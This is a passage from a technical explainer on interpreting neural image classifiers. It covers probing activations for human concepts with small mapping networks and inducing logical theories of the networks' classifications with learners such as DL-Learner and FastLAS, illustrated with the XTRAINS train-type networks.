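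Another advantage of linear classifiers is that their weights define a direction in activation space along which the concept's score rises. This direction is called a concept activation vector. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) uses these vectors to represent what a network has learned about a concept. A classifier with hidden layers has no single direction of this kind, although *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) describes a method by Crabbé and van der Schaar that extends concept detection to nonlinear probes.

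A more powerful probe may learn the concept itself instead of reading it from the main network's activations. In the extreme case, a large convolutional network given raw pixels could learn "passenger car" from enough labels, and its accuracy would reveal nothing about the main network. A large probe on an early layer comes close to this. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a probe's accuracy reflects its own capacity as well as the information in the activations, and researchers disagree about the remedy.

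Making the probe as weak as possible causes the opposite error. According to *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023), a linear probe underestimates the information in a layer because it detects only what a flat boundary can separate. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had another reason to distrust accuracy. Probes of a trained language model were often not much more accurate than probes of a randomly initialised one. They proposed measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which penalises a probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule.

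The train probes probably did little of the recognition themselves. de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues measured how well a linear model predicts each dataset's concepts straight from the pixels. On the trains it was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, while linear probes of the main networks' activations passed 90% on many of the same concepts. The probes also failed to read "has an open-roof car" from any of the three networks, which a probe that could recognise shapes unaided should have managed. The case is less convincing for the traffic signs, where the linear model reached 84% from the pixels alone.

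The same study compared five kinds of probe: two linear models (logistic regression and ridge regression), a combination of many decision trees, a plain neural network with ten hidden neurons, and the mapping network. The mapping network also had ten hidden neurons, but a procedure selected its inputs, and its training loss included a penalty of 0.001 times the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes useless weights towards zero.

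With all the available data, the mapping network was significantly more accurate than the other four on seven of the eight main networks, all but the scene classifier. Since the plain network had the same shape, the advantage must come from the penalty and the selection of inputs. Ridge regression, which also penalises large weights, did well on average too, so constraining a probe apparently mattered more than making it larger.

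The logic learner needs accurate concept values, and a more powerful probe may supply better ones. But if the theory is meant to describe the main network rather than the pictures, success with a weak probe is much better evidence that the network's activations already represented the concept. A sensible policy is to start with a single neuron for every concept and add a hidden layer only where the single neuron isn't accurate enough.

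### Selecting activations with Input Reduce

The mapping networks in the first experiments received every activation that entered or left a neuron in the main network's *dense part*, the final layers, where each neuron is connected to every neuron in the previous layer. A larger main network may have too many activations for this, and trying every subset of them is infeasible, since 10,000 activations have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets.

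De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's search procedure, Input Reduce, works backwards through the main network:

1. Start at the layer nearest the output, with an empty "best set".
2. Combine all the activations of this layer with the best set found so far.
3. Train a mapping network on the combined set and measure its accuracy on the validation pictures.
4. If the accuracy is a new record, or equals the record with fewer activations, save this set as the best set.
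5. Rank the activations by importance, discard the lowest-ranked 20% and go back to step 3. After nine rounds in a row without a new best set, or when no activations remain, leave this layer.
6. If the layer produced a new best set, move one layer towards the input and continue from step 2. Otherwise stop.

The user can also set a maximum size for the best set. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite ranked the activations by disturbing one input at a time and recording how much the mapping network's performance dropped. Every round trains a new mapping network, and going from 10,000 activations to four takes about 35 rounds. This is practical because the mapping networks are so small, and it needs no further labels.

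They ran the procedure on the four best-read relevant concepts of each main network. Accuracy is on the 1,000 test pictures:

| Main network | Concept | Accuracy with all dense-part activations | Accuracy after Input Reduce | Activations kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A (10,480 activations) | has a freight wagon | 93.7% | 92.6% | 453 |
| | war train | 97.2% | 99.3% | 4 |
| | empty train | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2 |
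| | has a reinforced car | 99.5% | 99.3% | 4 |
| Type B (10,464 activations) | has a freight wagon | 96.8% | 96.3% | 2,374 |
| | passenger train | 94.9% | 94.3% | 1,107 |
| | long train | 96.7% | 97.0% | 534 |
| | freight train | 95.2% | 94.9% | 1,247 |
| Type C (10,608 activations) | has a freight wagon | 94.6% | 95.0% | 519 |
| | rural train | 98.2% | 99.2% | 7 |
| | mixed train | 94.8% | 97.5% | 14 |
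| | has a long wagon | 98.1% | 98.1% | 12 |

The most striking result is for war trains, where the mapping network made about 28 mistakes per thousand pictures with 10,480 activations as input and about seven with four. Discarding useless inputs can help because each one makes the network more likely to fit chance patterns in the 800 training examples.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite report that the selected sets in the table contain about 5% of the activations on average, but hardly any of the concepts are close to that average. Six needed 14 activations or fewer, and the other six needed at least 453. For the first six, the main network seems to concentrate the concept in a few neurons. For the others, the information is either spread over hundreds of neurons or encoded in a form that a small mapping network can't extract from a few.

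The two groups partly follow the definitions of the train types. Type A consists of war trains and empty trains, and Type C consists of rural and mixed trains, so these are the last distinctions a network needs before its output. All four concepts were in the concentrated group. Passenger trains are likewise one of the two kinds of Type B train, but their classifier used 1,107 activations, and none of the Type B network's concepts was concentrated. The three networks' different architectures may account for some of this.

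A selected set of neurons shows some of the places where a concept can be read, but not necessarily all of them. If two neurons carry the same information, keeping both brings no benefit, so a discarded neuron may still respond to the concept. The search is also greedy, so it may miss the best set. It stops at the first layer that brings no improvement, even if a layer earlier in the network would have brought one. With only 200 validation pictures, a single picture shifts the accuracy by half a percentage point, so the choice between similar sets is partly luck.

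For the 2025 comparison of probes, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the search by lowering the patience from 8 to 3 and ranking each activation by the largest absolute weight attached to it, which requires no extra runs. When they shrank the main networks, these mapping networks lost hardly any accuracy, while other probes did worse, probably because Input Reduce can combine activations from several layers and the other probes each received a single layer. Lee and colleagues describe an alternative that selects neurons during training. It penalises both the absolute size and the square of each weight (the "elastic net"), then keeps the neurons that the classifier still relies on.

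### Finding the right layer

Many researchers probe only one layer, and they often choose it ad hoc. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a study of language models, describes the usual habits as probing the final layer, or trying a range of layers and reporting the best. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues relied partly on judgement in their 2025 study of training data. For the networks that classify birds, clothing and scenes, they probed only the last of four blocks of layers because the concepts did not seem present in the earlier ones.

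In an ordinary network each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so no layer can contain information about the picture that the previous layer lacked. The pixels already contain all the information about passenger cars that any later layer has, and a concept that is "not yet present" in a layer is one that is still hard to extract there. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* cites two older findings consistent with this. Alain and Bengio found that linear probes separate the output classes better in deeper layers, and attempts to reconstruct pictures from activations recovered photographic detail from shallow layers but less of it from deeper ones. A property that the network uses midway but not at the end may therefore be easiest to read in the middle layers. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* notes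 that a linear probe's estimate of the information often peaks there.

de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *Concept Probing*, proposed a method that picks the layer automatically for each concept. It assesses how *informative* a layer's activations are about the concept and how *regular* they are with respect to it, and they supported it with experiments on a range of networks and datasets. The reason for having two criteria is fairly clear from the argument above. If information were the only criterion, the earliest layer could never lose. Regularity presumably favours layers where pictures with the concept produce similar patterns of activation, so that a small classifier can learn the pattern from a few hundred examples.

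The layer is chosen separately for each concept, so a theory with four concepts might draw on four layers. This fits the Input Reduce results, in which concepts from the same network needed very different sets of activations. A person with one main network and a dozen concepts can instead train a probe on every layer and compare validation accuracies, but an automatic criterion becomes more valuable with deeper networks and more concepts.

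Recent work on language models chooses layers by other criteria, which suit other purposes. *Geometric Evolution Maps* tracks the direction of a linear probe across layers and selects the layer where it settles. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) selects the layer where the average score of the positive examples rises most steeply, provided that accuracy there is close to its peak. In these models each layer adds its output to a running total, so a probe may be accurate at a late layer only because that layer retains what a much earlier one computed. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) scores layers by several measures, partly on the hypothesis that middle layers compress redundant information and keep what the task needs.

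When inducing a theory, "passenger car" can be read equally well from a layer that only retains the concept or from the layer that computed it, because the logic learner needs only correct concept values. Where the concept forms matters when someone wants to alter it and observe the effect on the output.

### Is the main network needed to recognise the concepts?

The need for activations is open to question, because concepts can also be detected directly from the inputs. With 800 labelled pictures, one could train an ordinary image classifier for "passenger car" and give its predictions to the logic learner. For language models, Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge an even easier alternative, which is to prompt a language model to decide whether a text contains the concept.

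In the 2021 comparison, mapping networks usually beat convolutional networks trained on the same labels, even though de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite had only two designs of mapping network to choose from, which favoured the convolutional networks in one respect. The mapping networks were also much smaller and needed less computation to train. They do need the main network to process every picture, but anyone explaining its classifications has to run it anyway.

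The comparison is less decisive today than in 2021. The main networks had learned from 25,000 pictures of trains, while the convolutional networks were trained on at most about a thousand. A fairer comparison now would use a large pretrained image model, adapted to each concept with the same few hundred labels. Such a model might well match the mapping networks on ordinary photographs.

Even so, the more basic reason for using activations would remain. A separate classifier detects what is in the picture. If the main network confuses hexagons with circles, a separate classifier will go on labelling freight wagons correctly, and the confusion will never appear in the concept values. A mapping network has only the main network's activations to work with, so it has a chance of reproducing the confusion. (It is only a chance, because a mapping network may also find information that the main network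 ignores.)

### Checking what a mapping network responds to

High test accuracy doesn't prove that a mapping network has learned the intended concept. Because it has thousands of inputs, it might have learned to detect something else that tends to appear with passenger cars, in the test pictures as well. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite checked for this with an occlusion procedure that Zeiler and Fergus published in 2014. They covered part of a picture with a grey square, ran the altered picture through the main network, and recorded the mapping network's output. Repeating this with the square in every position produces a map of where covering the picture changes that output.

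In their three published examples, the outputs changed as the definitions require. In a picture with one passenger car, the output for "has a passenger car" dropped when the square covered that car. The second train had exactly two freight wagons, the minimum for a freight train, and covering either of them changed the prediction. The third train had two long wagons, and the output for "has a long wagon" fell only when the square overlapped both, because either one is enough to satisfy the concept.

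They then made 1,200 maps, using 100 pictures and the 12 mapping networks for the concepts in the table above. Given the concept, they could make sense of the map in 94% of the images.

This is reassuring about gross errors, because a mapping network that relied on the background landscape would have produced maps with the sensitive region outside the train. But the 94% is a weak measurement. The researchers judged their own maps by eye, already knowing which concept each was supposed to show. They also didn't compare them with maps for a wrong concept, so it is hard to tell how many of those would have seemed understandable too.

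Occlusion also can't separate properties that occupy the same place. If the passenger car in a picture is the only long wagon, a square over it hides both the passengers and the length, so mapping networks for the two concepts would give much the same map. A more precise test with artificial pictures would be to draw the same train twice, once with a circle in the wagon and once with a hexagon, and check whether the "passenger car" output changes while the "long wagon" output stays the same.

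### When to drop a concept

The plainest sign of failure is a test accuracy near 50% on balanced pictures, as with open-roof cars. Others take more looking for:

- Accuracy is high on the training pictures and much lower on the test pictures, so the mapping network has fitted accidents of the sample.
- Accuracy is still climbing steeply after several hundred labels, well past the point where relevant concepts usually level off.
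- Many outputs lie close to 0.5. The threshold hides this, because 0.51 and 0.99 both become "present".
- Two mapping networks contradict each other, for instance when one predicts "empty train" and another predicts "has a freight wagon" for the same picture. At least one must be wrong, and finding such cases requires no labels at all.

Before and after Input Reduce, all 12 mapping networks in the table would have passed the 90% threshold that Ferreira and colleagues applied in 2022.

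The 90% threshold is a convention, and measured accuracy has a margin of error. A score of 90% on 1,000 test pictures is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 88% to 92%. The bird and ImageNet concepts in the 2025 study had only 100 test pictures, which widens the range to about 84% to 96%, so chance largely determines whether a borderline concept passes.

Rare concepts have a worse problem, because researchers measure accuracy on balanced pictures, but the larger batch that goes to the logic learner need not be balanced. Suppose a concept is present in 5% of 3,000 pictures, and a mapping network is right 90% of the time both when the concept is present and when it is absent. The network finds 135 of the 150 real cases, but also marks the concept as present in 285 of the other 2,850 pictures. About two-thirds of its "present" values are wrong, even though it met the accuracy threshold.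 For rare concepts, a user should therefore check the share of "present" values that are correct at the concept's natural frequency, and perhaps raise the output threshold above 0.5.

Dropping a concept removes it from the theory's vocabulary, and the main network may depend on that concept, so other remedies are worth trying first. The first step is to check a sample of the labels, since systematic labelling errors do so much damage. The next steps are to try other layers or Input Reduce, then add a hidden layer to the classifier, and finally collect more labels. If a relevant concept still fails, a related one may be easier to read. In the Type B network, for example, "long train" was easier to read than "has a long wagon".

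## Inducing the theory with a logic learner

Each picture is now represented by a row of yes-or-no values, one for each concept whose mapping network passed the accuracy threshold, followed by the main network's classification. The logic learner receives only these rows, not the pictures, the activations or the correct labels.

### The learning task

Take the Type B network. Each picture X becomes an individual, c_X, and the rows become three sets of statements, which Fulde defines formally:

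- The background knowledge, BK, contains C(c_X) wherever the mapping network for concept C predicts that the concept is present in picture X.
- The positive examples, Pos, contain TypeB(c_X) for every picture that the main network classified as Type B.
- The negative examples, Neg, contain TypeB(c_X) for every picture that the main network rejected.

The learner has to find a hypothesis H, which is a set of formulas, such that

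BK ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in Pos
BK ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in Neg

The symbol ⊨ means "logically entails". Together with the concept values, the hypothesis must entail that each accepted picture is of Type B, and must not entail this for any rejected picture.

This task does not use the true labels. If the network accepts a train of three empty wagons, the picture goes into Pos, and rejecting the train counts as an error even though it is not of Type B.

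As stated, the task has a useless solution in which H just lists the positive examples. Lehmann and Hitzler (2009), in *Concept learning in description logics using refinement operators*, exclude it by requiring a single definition of the form Target ≡ C, where Target does not occur in C. They also prefer short definitions, and measure length by counting concept names, role names, quantifiers and connectives. For example, FreightTrain ⊓ LongTrain has length 3 and ¬EmptyTrain has length 2.

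A perfect definition may not exist. Eleven concepts allow at most 2,048 different rows, so at least 952 of 3,000 pictures repeat an earlier row. If the network accepts one picture and rejects another with the same row, every formula built from these concepts misclassifies one of them. Ngonga (2023), in *Concept Learning in Description Logics*, describes the practical aim as finding the expression with the best score.

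BK lists only the concepts that are present, which affects what the learner can find. Under the standard semantics of description logic, a missing fact is unknown rather than false, so the absence of EmptyTrain(c₁₇) does not establish ¬EmptyTrain(c₁₇). Lehmann and Hitzler describe the same difficulty with "has only". Even if all of a person's known children are boys, the person may not have only sons, because there could be another child. Their software therefore includes a reasoner that uses a form of closed-world reasoning, in which missing facts count as false. This suits the task well because a missing fact here means that a mapping network's output was negative. The built-in reasoner also stores earlier results, and it cut the average time for learning a definition of "uncle" from 13.4 seconds to 0.3.

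### How DL-Learner searches

There are too many possible definitions to try them all. Three concepts give eight possible rows, and a definition can accept or reject each one, so 2⁸ = 256 definitions differ in meaning. With 11 concepts there are 2²⁰⁴⁸, a number with 617 digits.

DL-Learner, the open-source program that Ferreira and colleagues used, starts from the most general description and makes it more specific. The most general description is ⊤ ("top"), which covers every individual. A *refinement operator* then generates more specific descriptions from it. It can:

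- replace ⊤ with a concept, a negated concept, or several of these joined by "or"
- replace a concept with one of its subclasses
- add a condition with "and"
- raise a count, for example from "has some freight wagon" to "has at least two".

A refinement covers only examples that its parent covers. If a description misses a positive example, all its refinements miss it too, so the program can abandon the whole branch. A description that covers too many negative examples is still worth refining.

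Lehmann and Hitzler rank the candidates with two formulas:

accuracy = 1 − (missed positives + covered negatives) ÷ (all examples)

score = accuracy + 0.5 × (gain in accuracy over the parent) − 0.02 × n

Here n is the length up to which the program has already generated refinements of the candidate. The weights 0.5 and 0.02 are defaults that a user can change. The search repeats the following steps:

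1. Pick the candidate with the highest score.
2. Generate its refinements of length n + 1.
3. Discard duplicates, such as B ⊓ A when A ⊓ B is already there.
4. Test the others on the examples, and rule out further work on any that miss too many positives.
5. Raise the candidate's n by one. Stop if a description is accurate enough.

A solution is "accurate enough" if the share of examples it gets wrong is no higher than a setting called *noise*. When noise is zero, the solution must get every example right.

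Because n rises at every visit, a candidate whose refinements bring no improvement gradually falls behind others. Lehmann and Hitzler also use this to prove that the search will end with a perfect definition if one exists in the description logic ALC, which has "and", "or", "not", "has some" and "has only". The operator can reach an equivalent of any such definition through a chain of refinements that never get shorter, and the search eventually visits each link in the chain because no other candidate can stay ranked first forever. The proof does not cover how long this takes or whether the result is the shortest possible.

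On a version of Michalski's original trains problem, the program first tests ⊤ and "train", which cover everything. It then tries "has a car", followed by "has a closed car", which covers all the positive trains and two negative ones. It ends with ∃hasCar.(Closed ⊓ Short), "has a car that is both closed and short", which separates the two groups.

Lehmann and Hitzler also compared DL-Learner with YinYang, an older learner for description logics, on a dataset about moral reasoning. YinYang's definitions had an average length of 69 and classified 50% of the held-out cases correctly, while DL-Learner's had a length of 8 and classified 97.8% correctly. The preference for short definitions did not reduce accuracy there.

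Users can choose from several algorithms with different stopping rules. One of them is CELOE, which by default continues searching after it finds a perfect definition, according to DL-Learner's source code. It stops when it reaches another limit, such as a maximum running time, and keeps the ten best results. CELOE is also included in the software library Ontolearn and, according to that library's documentation, searches for compact expressions that fit the examples.

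The main drawback is that the search is slow, because each candidate has to be tested by logical reasoning. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* mentions a faster alternative, ECII, which searches a more restricted set of formulas. Ngonga adds that a candidate's score often doesn't show whether refining it further will lead to a better definition. Suppose the right definition is "exactly one of A and B", and the four possible combinations of A and B are equally common. A ⊔ B is right on three of the four. The next step, (A ⊓ ¬B) ⊔ B, is still right on only three, so it appears useless, but one further step gives (A ⊓ ¬B) ⊔ (B ⊓ ¬A), which is right on all four.

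### The search by hand

The following eight invented trains are enough to show how the search works. The concepts are "passenger train" (P), "freight train" (F) and "long train" (L). The mapping networks make no mistakes here, and the noise setting is zero.

| Train | Wagons | P | F | L | Main network's classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two short passenger cars | yes | no | no | Type B |
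| 2 | three short passenger cars | yes | no | yes | Type B |
| 3 | three short freight wagons | no | yes | yes | Type B |
| 4 | one long passenger car, two short freight wagons | yes | yes | yes | Type B |
| 5 | two short freight wagons | no | yes | no | other |
| 6 | three short empty wagons | no | no | yes | other |
| 7 | one short empty wagon | no | no | no | other |
| 8 | one short freight wagon | no | no | no | other |

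**Start.** ⊤ covers all eight trains and is right about four of them, so its accuracy is 0.5.

At length 1, P misses train 3, F misses trains 1 and 2, and L misses train 1. Each misses a positive example, so the program discards all three.

**Length 2.** The candidates are ¬P, ¬F and ¬L. Each misses at least two positive examples, so these go as well.

**Length 3.** F ⊔ L misses train 1. P ⊔ F covers all four positive examples and wrongly covers train 5. P ⊔ L also covers all four, and wrongly covers train 6. Both have an accuracy of 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875, a gain of 0.375 over ⊤. The program has generated refinements of ⊤ up to length 2 before this step, so the new candidates begin with n = 2 and a score of

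0.875 + 0.5 × 0.375 − 0.02 × 2 = 1.0225

The score of ⊤ has meanwhile dropped to 0.5 − 0.02 × 3 = 0.44, so the program turns to the two new candidates.

**Length 5.** Adding a condition takes at least two symbols, so nothing new appears at length 4. At length 5, the program can refine P ⊔ F to P ⊔ (F ⊓ L). This covers trains 1 to 4 and no others, and the search stops. The result is

TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ (FreightTrain ⊓ LongTrain)

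P ⊔ L leads to the same definition with the last two concepts swapped, so the program has to check for duplicates.

Suppose the network wrongly accepts train 6, the one with three empty wagons. Train 6 then becomes a positive example, so P ⊔ L, which has length 3, fits every example. The learner would return "passenger trains or long trains", which describes this network accurately even though it is a bad definition of Type B.

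Changing the noise setting to 15% has a different effect, because a solution then needs an accuracy of only 0.85. P alone reaches 0.875, so the search could end at length 1 with "passenger trains". That theory would omit freight trains, which are needed only to classify train 3 correctly. A noise allowance applies equally to misread pictures and to rare kinds of train that the network handles differently, so a generous one may hide the behaviour that a user is looking for.

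### Answer set programs and default rules

According to Fulde, the procedure works with any language that can state which concepts an individual belongs to and that has a defined notion of logical consequence. Ferreira and colleagues chose description logic so that they could compare their theories directly with the dataset's ontology.

This work made little use of description logic's expressive power. Description logic is good at expressing relations between individuals, such as trains and their wagons. But the mapping networks classify whole pictures, so the background knowledge contains no individual wagons. The learner received even a concept such as ∃has.FreightWagon as an indivisible label. It could combine such labels only with "and", "or" and "not", which many other languages can do just as well.

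One alternative is *answer set programming*, in which a theory is a list of if-then rules. The theory of the eight trains takes two rules:

typeB(X) if passenger_train(X)
typeB(X) if freight_train(X) and long_train(X)

Two rules with the same conclusion express "or". The word "not" means "there is no way to derive this", so missing facts count as false by default. An answer set is a set of conclusions that the program supports. A program can have several answer sets, which is useful for problems with more than one acceptable solution, but a theory of a classifier needs only one.

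ILASP and FastLAS both learn answer set programs. Law, Russo and colleagues (2020), in *FastLAS*, give the usual quantity to minimise when the examples may contain errors:

total = length of the rules + penalties for the examples that the rules get wrong

The eight trains show how the penalty works. Count one unit of length for each conclusion and each condition, and give every example the same penalty, p. The first rule alone has length 2 and gets train 3 wrong, for a total of 2 + p. Both rules together have length 5 and no errors, for a total of 5. An empty program classifies nothing as Type B, gets four trains wrong and has a total of 4p. The empty program therefore wins if p is below ⅔, the single rule wins if p is between ⅔ and 3, and the full theory wins if p is above 3. With thousands of pictures the errors add up, so a much smaller penalty is enough to justify a second rule. (The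 choice of penalty is really a choice between fidelity and readability.)

ILASP begins by listing every rule that the user's settings allow. For the eight trains there are 27, since each of the three concepts can appear in a rule, appear negated or be left out. The number triples with each additional concept and reaches 177,147 for 11. FastLAS avoids the full list by building rules from the examples:

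1. Write the longest possible rule for each positive example. Train 3 gives "Type B if freight, long and not passenger".
2. Look for what these rules have in common, because a shared part can cover several examples at once.
3. Shorten each rule as far as possible without making it apply to a negative example. The rule from train 3 shrinks to "freight and long", since "freight" alone would let in train 5 and "long" alone would let in train 6. The rules from the other positive trains shrink to "passenger".

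Only two of the 27 rules remain, and the solver chooses from these two. In Law and colleagues' own small example, the same steps reduce 72 rules to two. Law and colleagues prove that the reduced set always contains an optimal solution if the scoring function can evaluate each rule separately.

Users can also supply their own scoring function. Law and colleagues note that a missed case is the more dangerous error in medical diagnosis, while in access control wrongly letting someone in may be worse. A person explaining a network used for either purpose could weight the theory's errors accordingly.

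In the first release of FastLAS, programs could have only one answer set, and a concept being learned could not serve as a condition in a rule. FastLAS therefore could not have defined "long freight train" and then used it to define Type B. According to the project's page, *Fast Learning from Answer Sets*, a second release in 2021 lifted some of these restrictions. Law, Broda and Russo (2022), in *Search Space Expansion for Efficient Incremental Inductive Logic Programming from Streamed Data*, then added a way to extend the reduced set when new examples arrive, without repeating the earlier work or losing the guarantee. This would be convenient for describing a network, because one can always run more pictures through it for new examples.

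*Default rules*, a third option, state what normally holds and then list exceptions, as in "a passenger train is of Type B unless it is abnormal" and "an empty train is abnormal". Exceptions can have their own exceptions. People often explain categories this way, and such rules can be much easier to follow than one long formula. The FOLD family of learners builds default rules greedily. These learners add the condition that looks best at the moment, finish one rule, set aside the examples it covers and begin the next. This is fast, but an unlucky early choice stays in the theory. Lehmann and Hitzler give this as their reason for treating every candidate as a complete solution, which takes more time and memory.

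| Learner | What it can express | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| DL-Learner | One definition per class, with "and", "or", "not", relations and counts | A perfect definition if one exists in ALC, though not the shortest |
| ILASP | Answer set programs, including ones with several answer sets | The lowest total of length and penalties among the allowed rules |
| FastLAS (first release) | Answer set programs with one answer set and no learned concept as a condition | The lowest total, for any score that treats rules separately |
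| FOLD family | Default rules with nested exceptions | No guarantee of the shortest or most accurate theory |

The guarantee from ILASP and FastLAS seems more useful for this procedure than DL-Learner's. When the mapping networks are imperfect, a perfect definition will usually not exist, so DL-Learner's theorem does not apply, but an optimal total is still meaningful. DL-Learner would be the better choice if the mapping networks described individual wagons and their relations, and the user wanted the result in the format of an existing ontology.

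### The theories of 2022

Ferreira and colleagues used the same 11 concepts for all three main networks. Seven describe whole trains: empty, freight, long, mixed, passenger, rural and war train. The other four are "has a freight wagon", "has a long wagon", "has an open-roof car" and "has a reinforced car". They induced each theory from 3,000 pictures, tested it on 1,000 others and repeated the experiment 20 times. According to Fulde, they chose an algorithm in DL-Learner that favours short theories.

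The table shows the most common definitions and the average scores over the 20 runs. The scores come from a June 2022 talk by Leite and colleagues.

| Type | Most common definition | Fidelity | Agreement with the dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain | 99.72% ± 0.18 | 99.92% ± 0.35 |
| B | (FreightTrain ⊓ LongTrain) ⊔ (PassengerTrain ⊓ ¬EmptyTrain) | 98.71% ± 0.31 | 99.83% ± 0.76 |
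| C | MixedTrain ⊔ RuralTrain | 99.33% ± 0.32 | 99.52% ± 1.52 |

At these fidelities, the theories disagree with the network on about three of 1,000 test pictures for Type A, 13 for Type B and seven for Type C. The scores in the last column come from a test without the neural networks, in which Ferreira and colleagues applied the theories to the true concept labels and compared the results with the true train types.

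Separate test pictures are essential, because a search through so many formulas can easily find one that fits its examples by chance. The train theories passed their test comfortably, but *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* shows how often chance fits may occur. In its experiments on farm images, DL-Learner produced formulas that linked single neurons to visual features such as texture, and only 13,164 of 48,013 neuron-feature pairs (27.4%) held up on new images. Single neurons are harder to describe than output classes, though, since a neuron need not respond to anything that has a name.

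The learner's definitions of Types A and C match those in the ontology. They were easy to find because the list of concepts already contained both halves of each definition, so the learner only had to pick the right pair out of at most 55 and join it with "or". These two definitions show that the whole chain works, from activations to formulas, but they are little evidence of how well the learner handles difficult definitions.

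Type B was harder, because "long freight train" was not on the list. The learner reconstructed it from "freight train" and "long train", exactly as the ontology defines it. The definitions then differ in one respect:

- Ontology: PassengerTrain ⊔ (LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain)
- Induced: (PassengerTrain ⊓ ¬EmptyTrain) ⊔ (LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain)

Fulde describes the induced definition as a subclass of the ontology's, meaning that every train that fits the induced definition also fits the ontology's. For real trains the two are equivalent, because no passenger train can be empty and so the "not empty" condition excludes nothing.

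The learner favours short formulas, and the extra condition lengthens the definition from 5 to 8, so it must have improved the fit to the 3,000 pictures. The most likely reason is that the mapping networks sometimes contradicted each other. If the one for "passenger train" wrongly accepted some empty trains, and the one for "empty train" recognised them, the extra condition would correct the mistake. In the 2021 experiments, "passenger train" was indeed the least accurate of the four relevant concepts that were read best from the Type B network, at 94.9%.

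The condition probably corrects an error in one of the probes, though a reader who didn't know the ontology might conclude that the network checks whether passenger trains are empty. When an induced theory contains a condition that its other concepts already imply by definition, a user should look at the pictures for which the condition changes the theory's output before interpreting it.

For Type C, agreement with the dataset's labels varied much more between runs (± 1.52) than fidelity did (± 0.32). In some runs, the learner apparently found a definition that fit the labels noticeably worse but matched the network about as well as usual.

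### How mapping errors spread

A misread concept can mislead the learner during induction, and it can also make a good theory give the wrong answer afterwards.

The second effect is easy to calculate when a theory joins two concepts with "or" or "and" and each mapping network is right 95% of the time, independently of the other.

| True values of the two concepts | "Or" gives the right result | "And" gives the right result |
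|---|---|---|
| both false | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% | 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 99.75% |
| exactly one true | 1 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 95.25% | 1 − 0.95 × 0.05 = 95.25% |
| both true | 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 99.75% | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% |

With "or", a single false alarm is enough to put a train in the class, so trains with neither concept are misclassified most often. An "and" definition excludes a train if either concept is missed. If half the pictures show neither concept and half show exactly one, a perfect "or" definition gives the right result in only 92.75% of cases.

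More concepts make this worse. A theory that joins four concepts with "or" gives the right result for a picture that shows none of them 0.95⁴ = 81.5% of the time. Short theories are therefore preferable even for a user who doesn't mind reading long ones.

The measured fidelities are better than this calculation suggests. In 2021, the mapping networks for "war train" and "empty train" were 97.2% and 99.4% accurate when they used all the dense-part activations. If their errors were independent, a train that was neither would get the right result 96.6% of the time, yet the fidelity for Type A a year later was 99.72%. The 2022 mapping networks may have been more accurate. But mapping networks probably also share some of the main network's errors, since they take its activations as input, and in those cases the theory agrees with the network even though both are wrong.

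The figures for Type A fit this explanation. The main network was about 99% accurate, so it misclassified roughly ten pictures in a thousand, but the theory's classifications differed from the network's on only about three. The most common definition is correct for real trains, so it could match most of the network's mistakes only if the mapping networks got the concepts wrong in the same pictures. This evidence is only suggestive because the accuracy is rounded, but it supports reading concepts from activations instead of from the pictures.

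Scattered errors do less harm during induction, because 3,000 pictures usually contain enough correct rows to outweigh them. The high agreement with the dataset's labels suggests that the errors left the definitions mostly intact. Errors that repeat in the same kind of picture cause more trouble, because the learner can gain accuracy by adding a condition that corrects them.

Overall, Ferreira and colleagues found that the theories' fidelity correlated with the mapping networks' average accuracy (r = 0.8161, p < 0.0001). A linear relation with average accuracy accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in fidelity (r² = 0.67). Some of the rest may arise because an inaccurate mapping network for a concept that the theory doesn't mention lowers the average without affecting fidelity.

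The learner can be made to allow for such errors. Law and colleagues' formula can give each example a different penalty, so a user could assign a lower one to a picture for which several mapping networks gave outputs close to 0.5. *FFNSL* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2023) combines neural networks with a logic learner that can learn from noisy examples. Fulde reports that Ferreira and colleagues suggested inducing probabilistic theories, which would take the accuracy of each mapping network into account. A definition that relied on "passenger train" would then carry more uncertainty than one that relied on "empty train", and a reader could see which parts of the theory depend on less accurate mapping networks.

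## Extracting rules over neurons first and naming the neurons afterwards

The work described so far starts with a list of concepts and a few hundred labelled pictures for each one. Several research groups instead learn the rules first. They compare each neuron's activation with a threshold to get a symbol that is true ("on") or false ("off"), and give these symbols to a rule learner. They then look for human names for only the neurons that appear in the rules. For example, if the learner returns "class 2 if neuron 54 is on and neuron 3 is off", a person or a program then has to find out that neuron 54 responds to bathtubs and neuron 3 to beds.

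Extracting rules first makes sense when nobody has a list of concepts or when labels are scarce. It can also expose a shortcut that nobody would have listed, because a neuron can appear in a rule before anyone has named what it detects. This approach also avoids using a mapping network, which might learn a concept itself rather than find it in the main network. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024) point out in *NeSyFOLD* that the method of Ferreira and colleagues needs several networks besides the main one, whereas their system needs no additional networks.

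The drawback is that this approach assumes each important neuron stands for something a person could name. The Type B trains network gives some reason to doubt this, because each of the four concepts still needed hundreds of activations after Input Reduce. A rule over a handful of neurons may be unable to express a concept spread so widely. Since every neuron in a rule needs a name, some will also get a wrong one, and the reader is unlikely to notice because a wrong name doesn't make the rule harder to read.

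### From filters to rules

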